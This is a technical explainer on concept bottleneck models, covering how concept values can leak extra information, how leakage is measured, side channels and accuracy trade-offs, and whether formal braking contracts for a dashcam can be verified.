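On birds, the standard classifier generally had higher accuracy under smoothing and larger certified distances than the bottleneck, especially with more noise. When the researchers certified against changes to concepts instead, the bottleneck's results were similar or worse. When attacked, the bottleneck was more robust than the standard classifier to changes in the generator's internal code, but less robust to changes in concepts.

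Adding concepts didn't consistently help. On the ten-class dataset, with 27 concepts and the largest number of switched concepts, the bottleneck changed its answer in 9.29% of cases and the standard classifier in 9.42%. With 36 concepts, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the standard classifier, in 3.11% of cases compared with 2.65%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks change where a model is sensitive without making it more robust overall.

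These certificates can't supply the guarantees an encoder's contract needs. They cover the final answer instead of the concept values, and they measure distance inside an image generator instead of in pixels. They also apply to the most common answer over many noisy copies, so a deployed system would have to compute that answer each time. Zhang and colleagues studied only bottlenecks added to already trained networks, and they warn that models trained end to end with concepts may behave differently.

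### Comparison with an end-to-end network of the same size

If an encoder and an end-to-end network have the same layers and differ only in what they output, a verifier has to do much the same arithmetic on the same pixels for both. Naming the outputs doesn't shorten this calculation. In the driving test, this calculation, not the rules, limited the proofs.

Verifying an encoder may even involve proving more than an end-to-end check does, because a contract may require many concepts to stay the same rather than one decision. If each of the 112 bird concepts were provably stable on 99% of images, and the failures were independent, all 112 would be stable on only about 32% of images. An engineer can reduce what must be proved by requiring stability only for the concepts that settle the decision. In the five-concept braking example, *red* = 1 was enough to guarantee braking, so for images close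 to a photograph of a red light, the verifier could check *red* alone.

On the current evidence, an interface doesn't make the encoder easier to verify at the same size. Koh and colleagues found that concept-trained networks lost less accuracy when backgrounds changed, which gives some reason to hope that concept training produces more stable networks, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain. There seems to be no published comparison of pixel-level proofs for a matched encoder and end-to-end network.

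A concept bottleneck makes a successful proof more useful, because engineers can reuse proofs about the concept *red* when the braking rule changes, just as they can reuse tests. An end-to-end network would need new training and a new proof. Engineers could also give each concept its own small network and verify the networks one at a time, which might be considerably easier, though that gain would come from the networks' smaller size.

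## Whether concept values carry only the information their names suggest

Even if a verifier proves that *red* is stable near every test photograph, the value may carry more information than its name suggests. Under the contract, the value is a report on red lights, but an encoder can use the decimals of a probability such as 0.93 to pass on other information. Researchers call this leakage, which means that the predicted concept values contain information that the true values do not.

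### Ten classes in the second decimal

Suppose the drivers in the training data often turned right on red at one kind of junction, and the concept list doesn't mention junctions. An encoder could sort junctions into ten types, numbered 0 to 9, and write the number into the second decimal place of *red*. It would output 0.90 to 0.99 when there is a red light and 0.00 to 0.09 when there isn't. These values always round to the right answer, so the encoder would have perfect concept accuracy.

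The head can read the number back. Let type 3 be the junction where drivers turned on red, and let the car brake when this score is above 0:

2·*red* − 1 − 200·max(0, 0.01 − |*red* − 0.93|)

The last term is a narrow spike that a few ReLU units can compute. The score is 1 at *red* = 1 and −1 at *red* = 0, so an engineer who checks both inputs has proved that the head handles hard values (0 and 1) correctly. But at *red* = 0.93 the score is 0.86 − 2 = −1.14, so the car drives on even though the display shows "red light".

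The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the values this encoder produces. A solver that checked the whole range from 0.9 to 1 would find 0.93 as a counterexample. If a head provably brakes at every value of *red* above 5/7, as the earlier linear one does, it brakes there whatever the decimals encode, and leakage can affect only the decisions that the proof leaves open. In the linear example, a car in front didn't guarantee braking, so two images with identical displays could still get different decisions.

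*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) uses points on a plane to show that such a code can arise without anyone designing it. The points form four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half, and the right answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1 in that order, so the true concept doesn't help to predict the answer. If an encoder converts height into a probability with a sigmoid, the clusters get values of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. All four round to the correct concept label, but a classifier trained on the unrounded values can learn which answer goes with each. In the experiment, a simple classifier was 85.6% accurate with the unrounded values and 49.5% accurate with the rounded ones, although the encoder had learned only from concept labels.

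### The first warnings

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found leakage in the knee X-ray task by giving models only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared these models with a head that received the true value of the same concept. The table shows the error in the predicted grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

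| Source of concept values | One concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

A jointly trained model predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than a head given the true value of that concept. The model's value for that concept must have contained a lot of information about the grade that the concept's name didn't suggest.

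Margeloiu and colleagues thought that independent and sequential training avoided the problem because the encoder never learns from the answers. Their figures suggest a little leakage there too. For the sixth concept, the independent model's error was 0.65 with predicted values, but the same head's error was 0.70 with the true values. The predicted values could hardly have improved on the true ones without carrying extra information about the grade.

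Later that year, Mahinpei and colleagues found clear leakage under sequential training, in an experiment that Lockhart and colleagues describe. The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the model should have done no better than chance, but it was about 69% accurate. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler head, accuracy was 67.3% with soft concept values and 50.5% with rounded ones.

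### Counting the extra information

These experiments show that leakage exists, but measuring it requires information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely answers and about 3.3 bits for ten equally likely junction types. The mutual information between a and y is

I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a)

where H(y | a) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once a is known. If the junction type has nothing to do with the light, the true value of *red* carries no information about it, while the encoder's decimals carry all 3.3 bits.

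Parisini and colleagues use this to define two scores. Concepts-task leakage measures how much more the predicted value ĉᵢ reveals about the answer than the true value cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

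Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers average them over concepts or pairs of concepts.

Their first example has two binary concepts and the answer "c₁ or c₂", which is the dashcam's braking rule with *red* as c₁ and *car* as c₂. They trained one model with hard concepts and jointly trained two with soft concepts, weighting concept errors by λ = 1 in one and λ = 0.01 in the other. At λ = 1, the first concept's values already varied with the second concept and with the answer, although rounding them gave essentially the same concept accuracy as in the hard model. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's values looked more like the answer's than the concept's own.

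A case with invented numbers shows what the scores measure. Suppose red lights and cars in front each appear in half of all frames, independently. Braking is right in three quarters of frames, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. A red light makes braking certain and its absence leaves the odds even, so knowing the true value of *red* removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. Now let the encoder output these values for *red*:

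- 0.9 if there is a red light
- 0.3 if there is no red light but there is a car in front
- 0.1 if there is neither

All three predicted values round correctly, but each one determines the answer and so removes 100% of the uncertainty about it, which makes the concepts-task leakage 0.62. If *car* is always exactly right, the interconcept leakage between the two concepts is 0.41.

The head can now ignore *car* and brake whenever *red* is above 0.2. In use, the display and the braking are right in every frame. But when someone supplies the true concept values, the head doesn't brake if *red* = 0 and *car* = 1, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An engineer who checked the four hard inputs would immediately find this counterexample to the braking rule, and so couldn't prove it. Leakage can therefore make a valid proof irrelevant, as with the junctions, or stop an engineer from proving a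 rule about a system that works.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when their heads receive true concept values. They took the accuracy of the same kind of head trained on true values and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own head on true values. Because both heads are of the same kind, the difference reflects leakage and not a head too simple for the task.

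This loss can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Two models of coloured 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both had perfect concept and answer accuracy to three decimal places. When given the true concept values, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

Across eight dataset settings, concepts-task leakage correlated with the loss at between 0.49 and 0.84, and the correlation was statistically significant in every setting. Interconcept leakage correlated with the loss at between 0.41 and 0.86, and the correlation was significant in five settings. Both scores did better overall than an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which also gave fairly high values for models with hard concepts.

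Parisini and colleagues call their scores strongly predictive, which seems fair for the best cases. But the weakest results came from photographs of skin lesions, which are closer to real use than the synthetic shapes. A correlation of 0.49 explains only about a quarter of the variation between models, so a low score there would be weak evidence that a head uses its concepts as named.

### What makes models leak

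One cause of leakage is giving concept errors too little weight during training. Raising this weight, λ, reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' tests but never eliminated it. When λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly or leaked more again.

A second cause of leakage is an encoding that can hold more information than the concept needs. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, can hold even more, and their designers accept some leakage in return for accuracy. These models kept essentially the same accuracy on birds after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. They are also trained with corrected concepts, and Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets the vector that a correct value selects had become more informative about the answer than the alternative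 vector. Good performance after a correction can therefore be a result of leakage.

Removing a large share of the concepts also increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. The dashcam's list of two concepts would also encourage leakage, because drivers brake for pedestrians too, and a jointly trained encoder could reduce its error by encoding information about pedestrians in the values of *red* or *car*.

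The last cause of leakage is a head that is too simple for the task. When the right answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts, a linear head led to more leakage in seven of nine cases, because the encoder had to compute the nonlinear part. This may explain why Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept values helped less when their X-ray model had a linear head. Choosing a linear head because it is easy to verify can therefore make the concept values match their names less closely.

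### A training term that creates a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these causes all act on a flaw in the basic method. Training encourages each internal value zⱼ to contain everything needed to predict concept j, but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the whole image and still meet the training goal.

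They therefore subtract a third term from the quantity that training maximises, after the usual terms for the answer and the concepts:

γ Σⱼ D_KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

D_KL measures how far the distribution of zⱼ given the image is from a distribution that depends only on the true concept. Both are bell curves of the same width here, so D_KL is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. This penalty, whose strength is set by the constant γ, grows as the centre of the encoder's curve moves away from 3 for a concept that is present or from −3 for one that is absent. It pulls all images with the same concept value towards the same number, and random noise added to zⱼ obscures small differences that might encode other information.

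Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some known features out of the concept list. They then tested what share of the uncertainty about those features the internal values removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table gives this share, followed by the accuracy of the answers.

| Model | 3D shapes | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 45.5%, 100% | 19.8%, 72.1% | 3.8%, 77.4% |
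| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1%, 100% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
| New term, low γ | 2.5%, 100% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| New term, high γ | 0.0%, 30.1% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On the 3D shapes, a high γ removed all the measured leakage, and task accuracy fell to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably regard this as a success, because the listed concepts carry little information about the answer and the earlier models could only have scored 100% by using other information. Concept accuracy stayed almost the same on every dataset.

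A small leakage figure doesn't show that leakage has a small effect on decisions. On the shapes with low γ, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model still got every answer right. Either very little extra information was enough, or the model leaked something the test didn't look for, such as the shape itself, which was the answer.

The results on photographs are much less encouraging for a dashcam. On CIFAR-10, the new term reduced leakage by less than one percentage point, and the paper acknowledges that leakage is still hard to remove completely when images are highly varied. Like other training penalties, the term gives no guarantee about any particular image.

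### Whether hard concepts can leak

Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 removes the decimals. Parisini and colleagues say that an independently trained model with binary concepts can't leak by definition, because its encoder never learns from the answers and its head never receives the decimals. Lockhart and colleagues also attribute leakage solely to soft values.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, disagree. They state that binary values leak too, though less, and credit this finding to Mahinpei and colleagues. Their own experiments use only soft values. They define leakage as the information about the answer that all the predicted concepts add once the true concepts are known:

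I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

We can test both claims with an encoder whose mistakes correlate with the answer. Suppose half of all frames contain a red light, and the car should brake in all of them. Half of the remaining frames contain a pedestrian, and the car should brake in those too, but pedestrians aren't on the concept list. The encoder learns only from red-light labels and outputs 0 or 1. It detects every real red light, but in a fifth of the frames with a pedestrian and no red light, it mistakes a red coat for a red light.

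The encoder is wrong in 5% of frames, and the car should brake in all of those. A head that brakes only for *red* is right in 75% of frames when given the true values and in 80% when given the predicted ones. By Makonnen and colleagues' definition, the predicted value leaks about 0.054 bits. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score is 0.054/0.81, or about 0.07.

Binary concepts can leak even with independent training. Parisini and colleagues are right that this training gives the encoder no incentive to encode the answer, and in their experiments neither score differed significantly from zero for hard models. Their claim usually holds, but it is not guaranteed to.

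For a contract, the difference between hard and soft values is still large. A hard value that is always right equals the true value, so it can't add anything. All of its leakage has to be in its mistakes, and if it is wrong in a share e of frames, it can leak at most

−e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

bits. For e = 5% this is 0.29 bits. The encoder's error rate, which the contract has to limit anyway, therefore also limits leakage. Soft values have no such limit, since the junction code leaked 3.3 bits without a single rounding error.

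These limits add up over many concepts. With 112 bird concepts and an average error rate of 3.4%, the mistakes could in principle carry up to 24 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally likely species takes only 7.6 bits. Actual leakage is probably much lower, but the mistakes may well be related to the species. Since all training photographs of a species share the same labels, an encoder can predict wing pattern from anything that identifies the species. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, even with independent training. They caution that existing mapping methods may not suit these models.

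### A near-zero score for a model that ignores its concepts

Estimating leakage is difficult even when the definition is clear. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. In simulations with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, but a few were negative, although actual leakage cannot be.

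Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score can also miss information because it examines one concept at a time. Suppose an encoder hides a random-looking bit in the decimals of *red* and a second bit in the decimals of *car*, and the two bits match exactly when the car should brake. Neither bit alone reveals anything about braking, so the score is zero for both concepts, but a head can determine whether to brake by comparing the bits. A zero score doesn't rule out such a code, though training may be unlikely to find it.

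*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, shows a more practical problem. In one task, a model sorts pictures of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using body features such as foot shape. A known rule determines each robot's type. The researchers trained the models on six of ten foot types and tested them on all ten, so the concept list had a gap.

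They also tested a model by replacing some of its concept outputs with its own yes-or-no answers, so that 0.93 became "yes". This changes none of the answers, so a loss of accuracy means that the model was using information beyond them. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for the test.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change with own answers |
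|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based bottleneck has by far the best leakage scores, although they come from a single training run. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the robot's type from the image and uses its concepts only after someone corrects one. Its concept values contain almost no extra information because the model doesn't use them to make decisions in normal use. For the same reason, proofs about them don't cover those decisions.

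Almudévar and colleagues measured a model's internal values rather than its concept predictions, and they ranked the same design among the worst. On the 3D shapes, the design's leakage was 47.1%, slightly more than the end-to-end network's.

The test with the model's own answers detected leakage in the energy-based model where the leakage scores did not, and it needs no concept labels. When a language model or CLIP had chosen or labelled the concepts, the energy-based model's loss grew to between 40 and 45 points, while the concept embedding model's shrank to about 4 or 5. But the test keeps the encoder's mistakes, so it can't detect leakage through them, and the encoder that mistakes red coats for lights would pass.

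An engineer can rule out the energy-based model's problem without statistics by reading the program to see what the head receives. If its only inputs are *red* and *car*, each rounded to 0 or 1, then at most two bits from each image can reach the braking decision, however the network was trained.

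## How much accuracy an interface costs

Rounding *red* and *car* to 0 or 1 prevents the encoder from passing hidden information in their decimals, but it limits the information the head receives. If those two values don't determine whether to brake, the head can't reliably choose correctly, even when the answer is clear from the image.

### A missing pedestrian

Suppose the concept list includes red lights and cars in front but not pedestrians. Half of all frames show a red light or a car in front, and braking is right in all of them. In the other half, braking is right only in the fifth of frames that show a pedestrian. Even with perfect concept values, the best a head can do is brake for a red light or a car and otherwise drive on. It is then right in 90% of frames and wrong in the 10% where a pedestrian is the only reason to brake. A network that receives the whole image could be right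 every time.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, express the condition as mutual information. A concept list is complete if

I(y; x | c) = 0

which means that the image x reveals nothing about the answer y beyond what the true concept values c reveal. In the example, the concepts leave no uncertainty in half the frames. In the other half, the probability that braking is right is one in five, which leaves 0.72 bits. The image removes all of this uncertainty, so I(y; x | c) is 0.36 bits on average. Havasi and colleagues also define a completeness score,

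I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information that the concepts supply. Here it is 0.61/0.97, or about 0.63.

An incomplete list doesn't always lower accuracy. If the image only raised the probability that braking is right from 60% to 90%, it would add information, but braking would still be the best decision. A complete list can still lower accuracy if the head is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear head can get at most three of the four combinations right.

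### Shorter lists for birds and animals

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss of accuracy on the usual bird photographs and on 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They trained each model with a full concept list and again with a short one. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
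|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Hard concepts plus 20 unnamed values | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear head given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

Hard concepts reduce accuracy by almost nothing with the full lists, but by 17 points on birds and 24 on animals with the short lists. The opaque network has no concept bottleneck, yet its accuracy on birds differs by nearly four points between the two settings, so gaps smaller than that may only reflect details of training.

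The two losses have different causes. With a linear head, the true values of nine animal concepts give only 76.2% accuracy, well below the opaque network, so the short list lacks information. But the true values of 22 bird concepts give 84.9%, which is higher than the opaque network's accuracy. Most of the loss on birds therefore comes from the encoder's mistakes, probably because a short list has fewer correct values to make up for a wrong one.

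Other experiments measure how accuracy declines between these points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) varied the number of bird concepts in soft bottlenecks and found that shorter lists reduced accuracy most in the models that leak least, such as independently trained ones. Havasi and colleagues removed groups of concepts and likewise found that jointly trained soft models stayed more accurate than hard ones.

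Havasi and colleagues also compared hard and soft concepts using complete concept lists. They tested models on the birds and on hospital records, where a model had to predict a warning score between 0 and 15 from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The middle column shows how often a model got all 112 bird concepts right at once.

| Model | Bird species | All bird concepts right | Hospital score |
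|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% |

On birds, hard concepts did better here than soft ones with independent or sequential training, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the hard models had a two-layer head and the soft ones a linear head. The model in the fourth row identified 82.1% of the birds but got the full concept list right for only one photograph in a thousand, so an interface shouldn't be judged by its final answers.

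The autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green. An encoder that samples the two concepts separately reports both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour a quarter of the time. An autoregressive encoder can sample *red* first and then set *green* to the opposite. The autoregressive encoder nearly closed the gap with the best soft model.

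However, these hard models sample 200 sets of concept values for each image and average the head's answers, rather than simply rounding the encoder's probabilities. The decision therefore still depends on those probabilities and can reflect more than one bit per concept. A braking guarantee still holds in a modified form. If the head provably gives braking a probability of 1 whenever *red* = 1, the average probability of braking is at least the share of samples in which *red* = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes if *red* = 1 in more than half the samples.

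### Why the bird results flatter bottlenecks

The bird concepts are complete partly because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so the labels together identify the species. The autoregressive model got all the concepts right about as often as it got the species right, as we would expect if it recognised the species first and then filled in the concepts to match.

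*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses the original labels, which describe each photograph separately and agree with the species-level labels in only about 82% of cases. Given the original values for all 112 concepts, the best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, far below the 70% or more that published bottlenecks achieve. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because only one crowdworker labelled each photograph, sometimes incorrectly.

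They then restricted how much of the photograph the encoder could use for each concept score. With an ordinary network that could draw on the whole photograph, a linear classifier could identify 72% of species from the scores. This fell to 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Some of the decline came from losing useful evidence, because small patches also made the concept predictions worse. But much of the accuracy with the whole photograph seems to come from cues to the species that the concept names don't describe. The 112-concept bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, but the bird results suggest that a contract for a dashcam could reduce it much more, because the concept values have to describe the current frame.

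### When a model labels the concepts

Long concept lists need a lot of labelling, so many researchers now let CLIP or a language model choose the concepts and label the images. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting models still predict less accurately than standard image models. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (May 2026) states that they do, and Espinosa Zarlenga wrote the same in June, citing comparisons published in 2023 and 2024.

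*AnyBottle* (October 2026) reports matching or exceeding an opaque network's accuracy on six datasets, without human concept labels and with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. AnyBottle learned from that same network, which was weak on one of the datasets, ISIC-7. The accuracy gap may have closed for some tasks, but equal accuracy doesn't establish that the automatic concept values match the concepts' names.

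### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, avoid the loss by giving each concept more room. For every image and every concept i, the encoder computes one vector for "present", vᵢ⁺, one for "absent", vᵢ⁻, and a probability pᵢ. The head receives the mixture

pᵢ · vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · vᵢ⁻

A person who corrects a concept sets pᵢ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors come from the image, so any other information they contain still reaches the head after the correction. This extra information can largely make up for missing concepts. When Marcou and colleagues cut the list from 85 animal concepts to nine, the embedding model lost less than one point of accuracy. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a concept embedding model identified 81.8% of birds and an opaque network 81.7%. In the same comparison,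 the rule-selecting head that Debot and colleagues designed for formal checks scored 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species, so it presumably failed to train on this task.

A contract can no longer rely on the displayed probability to describe what the head receives. Saralajew and colleagues predicted species with 69.7% accuracy from a concept embedding model's displayed scores alone, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. With the original per-image labels, accuracy was 52.2% from the scores and 67.5% for the model. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

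Two images with *red* = 1 can therefore lead to different decisions, so checking the four combinations of *red* and *car* proves nothing. With vectors of 16 numbers, the dashcam's head would have 32 continuous inputs. An engineer could still try to prove that the head brakes for every vector in some region, then require the encoder to output a vector in that region whenever there is a red light. But a region of 16 unnamed numbers is no easier to explain to a traffic engineer than the hidden units of an ordinary network.

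### Side channels and how to limit them

A side channel keeps the named concepts, c, separate from the extra information. Havasi and colleagues add a set of hidden yes-or-no values, z, which the encoder learns without labels. The head receives both c and z. They used 20 hidden values for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. When they removed groups of concepts, adding the side channel made hard models as accurate as soft ones.

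Their design also includes a small second network that learns to guess z from the concepts alone. When its guesses replace the real z, the head receives information about the image only through the concepts. This restores the strict bottleneck contract, but the loss of accuracy also returns. Comparing the model with and without this replacement gives an estimate of the completeness score.

Debot and Marra use a similar comparison to measure reliance on a side channel. Their score is the share of images that get the same decision in both modes, and they add a training penalty for differences between the modes. They find that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that the penalty substantially reduces this reliance. However, the score is a less precise estimate than the paper suggests. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, the paper gives a 95% confidence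 interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it cites gives roughly 56% to 64%.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) offers simpler evidence that models rely heavily on side channels that bypass the concepts. Rounding the concept values substantially lowered a plain bottleneck model's accuracy in classifying birds but hardly affected models with a side channel.

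With the side channel on, equal concepts no longer force equal decisions. A weaker contract can survive if the proof covers every value the side channel could take. The linear braking head from earlier shows how. Its score was

−2 + 7·*red* + 6·*pedestrian* + 4·*car* − 2·*green* − 1·*leaving*

Suppose a side channel adds a number s to this score, and a final tanh function keeps s strictly between −1 and 1. The lowest score with *red* = 1 was 2, so it stays above 1 and the car still brakes. The lowest score with *pedestrian* = 1 was 1, so it stays above 0 and the car still brakes then too. If there is no red light, pedestrian or car in front, the score stays below −1 and the car doesn't brake. The side channel determines whether the car brakes in only one of the 32 combinations of concepts, when the light is green and a car in front isn't pulling away, because the score is then 0 + s.

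This proof doesn't depend on what s contains or how the network learned it. The limit also makes the channel weak. If a fallen tree blocks the road and all five concepts are 0, the score can't reach 0, so the car hits the tree even if the network detected it.

A one-way channel lets s take any positive value but never a negative one. Every guarantee that the car brakes still holds, and the network can also brake for the tree. The engineer loses only the guarantees against false alarms. For a system that has to brake, this seems better than either a strict bottleneck or an unrestricted bypass, though too many false alarms would make the car unusable.

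### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because people can't foresee or label every concept a task needs. Unless a model can get the missing information from the image some other way, it will be inaccurate however well it predicts the named concepts. In the dashcam example, a model with no leakage can't brake in response to a pedestrian alone, even one who is clearly visible.

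He also rejects the idea that a strict bottleneck makes up for its lower accuracy by offering a complete explanation. If its concept list is incomplete, its concepts also give only part of the reason for the right answer. If both models offer partial explanations and both respond to corrections, he sees little reason to choose the less accurate one.

Leakage is "benign", in his definition, if it meets two conditions. Let R be the extra information that remains after someone corrects the concepts.

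- Sufficiency: R contains what the concepts lack, so I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- Localisation: the part of the model that a correction to a concept changes carries that concept's information about the answer, so the head doesn't get it from somewhere else instead.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the usual joint training loss:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) + λ_int·L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y)

Here g(x | c) is the encoder's output after the true concept values replace the predicted ones. The last term penalises wrong answers after a full correction. With an ideal head, the lowest value this term can reach is

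H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), so it can lower the term only by putting more of the information about y that c lacks into R. In the pedestrian example, H(y | c) is 0.36 bits, and the term reaches zero only if R reveals whether braking is right. The loss doesn't directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than storing a second copy.

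He tested this on birds with 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did. Its accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts, whereas without the new term, large side channels like this one made corrections almost useless. The two models' heads also weighted the concepts similarly, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two bottlenecks trained from different random starts.

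The results held on several other datasets, including one with 143 automatically generated concepts. Marcou and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found the same pattern with their own design. Correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy when the model had 500 extra values and no such term. But the term can't fix every model. On an animal dataset with nine concepts, some soft bottlenecks became less accurate as people corrected their concepts, because each correction overwrote the number that held the leaked information.

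### Benign for corrections, not for proofs

These experiments are good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. But they measure average accuracy, and a proof has to hold for every input.

At the junctions where drivers in the training data turned right on red, the recorded answer is still "don't brake" when *red* is set to its true value of 1. The new training term therefore rewards an encoder that puts the junction type into R and a head that uses it to keep driving. Correcting *red* still has the right effect at every other junction, so the model could score well on every test above even though the contract "if *red* = 1, brake" is false.

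The sufficiency condition makes some failures unavoidable. If the concepts don't determine the right decision but the model still gets it right, it must make different decisions on some images with the same concepts. Benign leakage therefore always breaks the strict bottleneck's contract. Contracts such as "if *red* = 1, brake" can still be verified, but only by proving them for every possible R. If the head is linear and the extra units are unbounded, a single nonzero weight on one of those units can make such a proof impossible.

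The similar weights are also inconclusive, because even if the five largest are nearly the same, hundreds of smaller ones may together change the answer. Shortcuts and changed conditions are among the main concerns for a braking contract. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these concerns are legitimate but sets them aside because they affect neural networks generally.

An engineer who accepts his argument about incomplete lists can still pursue a proof by passing the extra information through a limited or one-way channel. None of these experiments limited the channel's effect on the decision, so how much accuracy such a channel would recover on real images is unknown.

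### Doing without the interface in driving

Designers of self-driving cars face the same choice on a larger scale. In a modular driving system, one component detects objects, another predicts their movements, and a planner chooses a path from the resulting list. An end-to-end system learns to map camera images directly to a path.

Advocates of end-to-end driving object that engineers choose the interface's variables by hand and leave out things that matter. An entry such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" doesn't record that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. Errors also accumulate, because a planner can't avoid a cyclist that the detector missed. If each of four stages is right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole system is right about 96% of the time. Training all the stages together can reduce these losses, but it also encourages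 leakage.

Both objections have parallels in the image experiments. The nine animal concepts left out information needed for the answer, and encoder errors lowered the 22-concept bird model's accuracy from a possible 84.9% to 47.9%. But the loss nearly vanished with 85 animal concepts, and a driving system's list is far richer than nine yes-or-no values. The results support the argument in principle but don't show how much accuracy a driving system would lose with a good interface.

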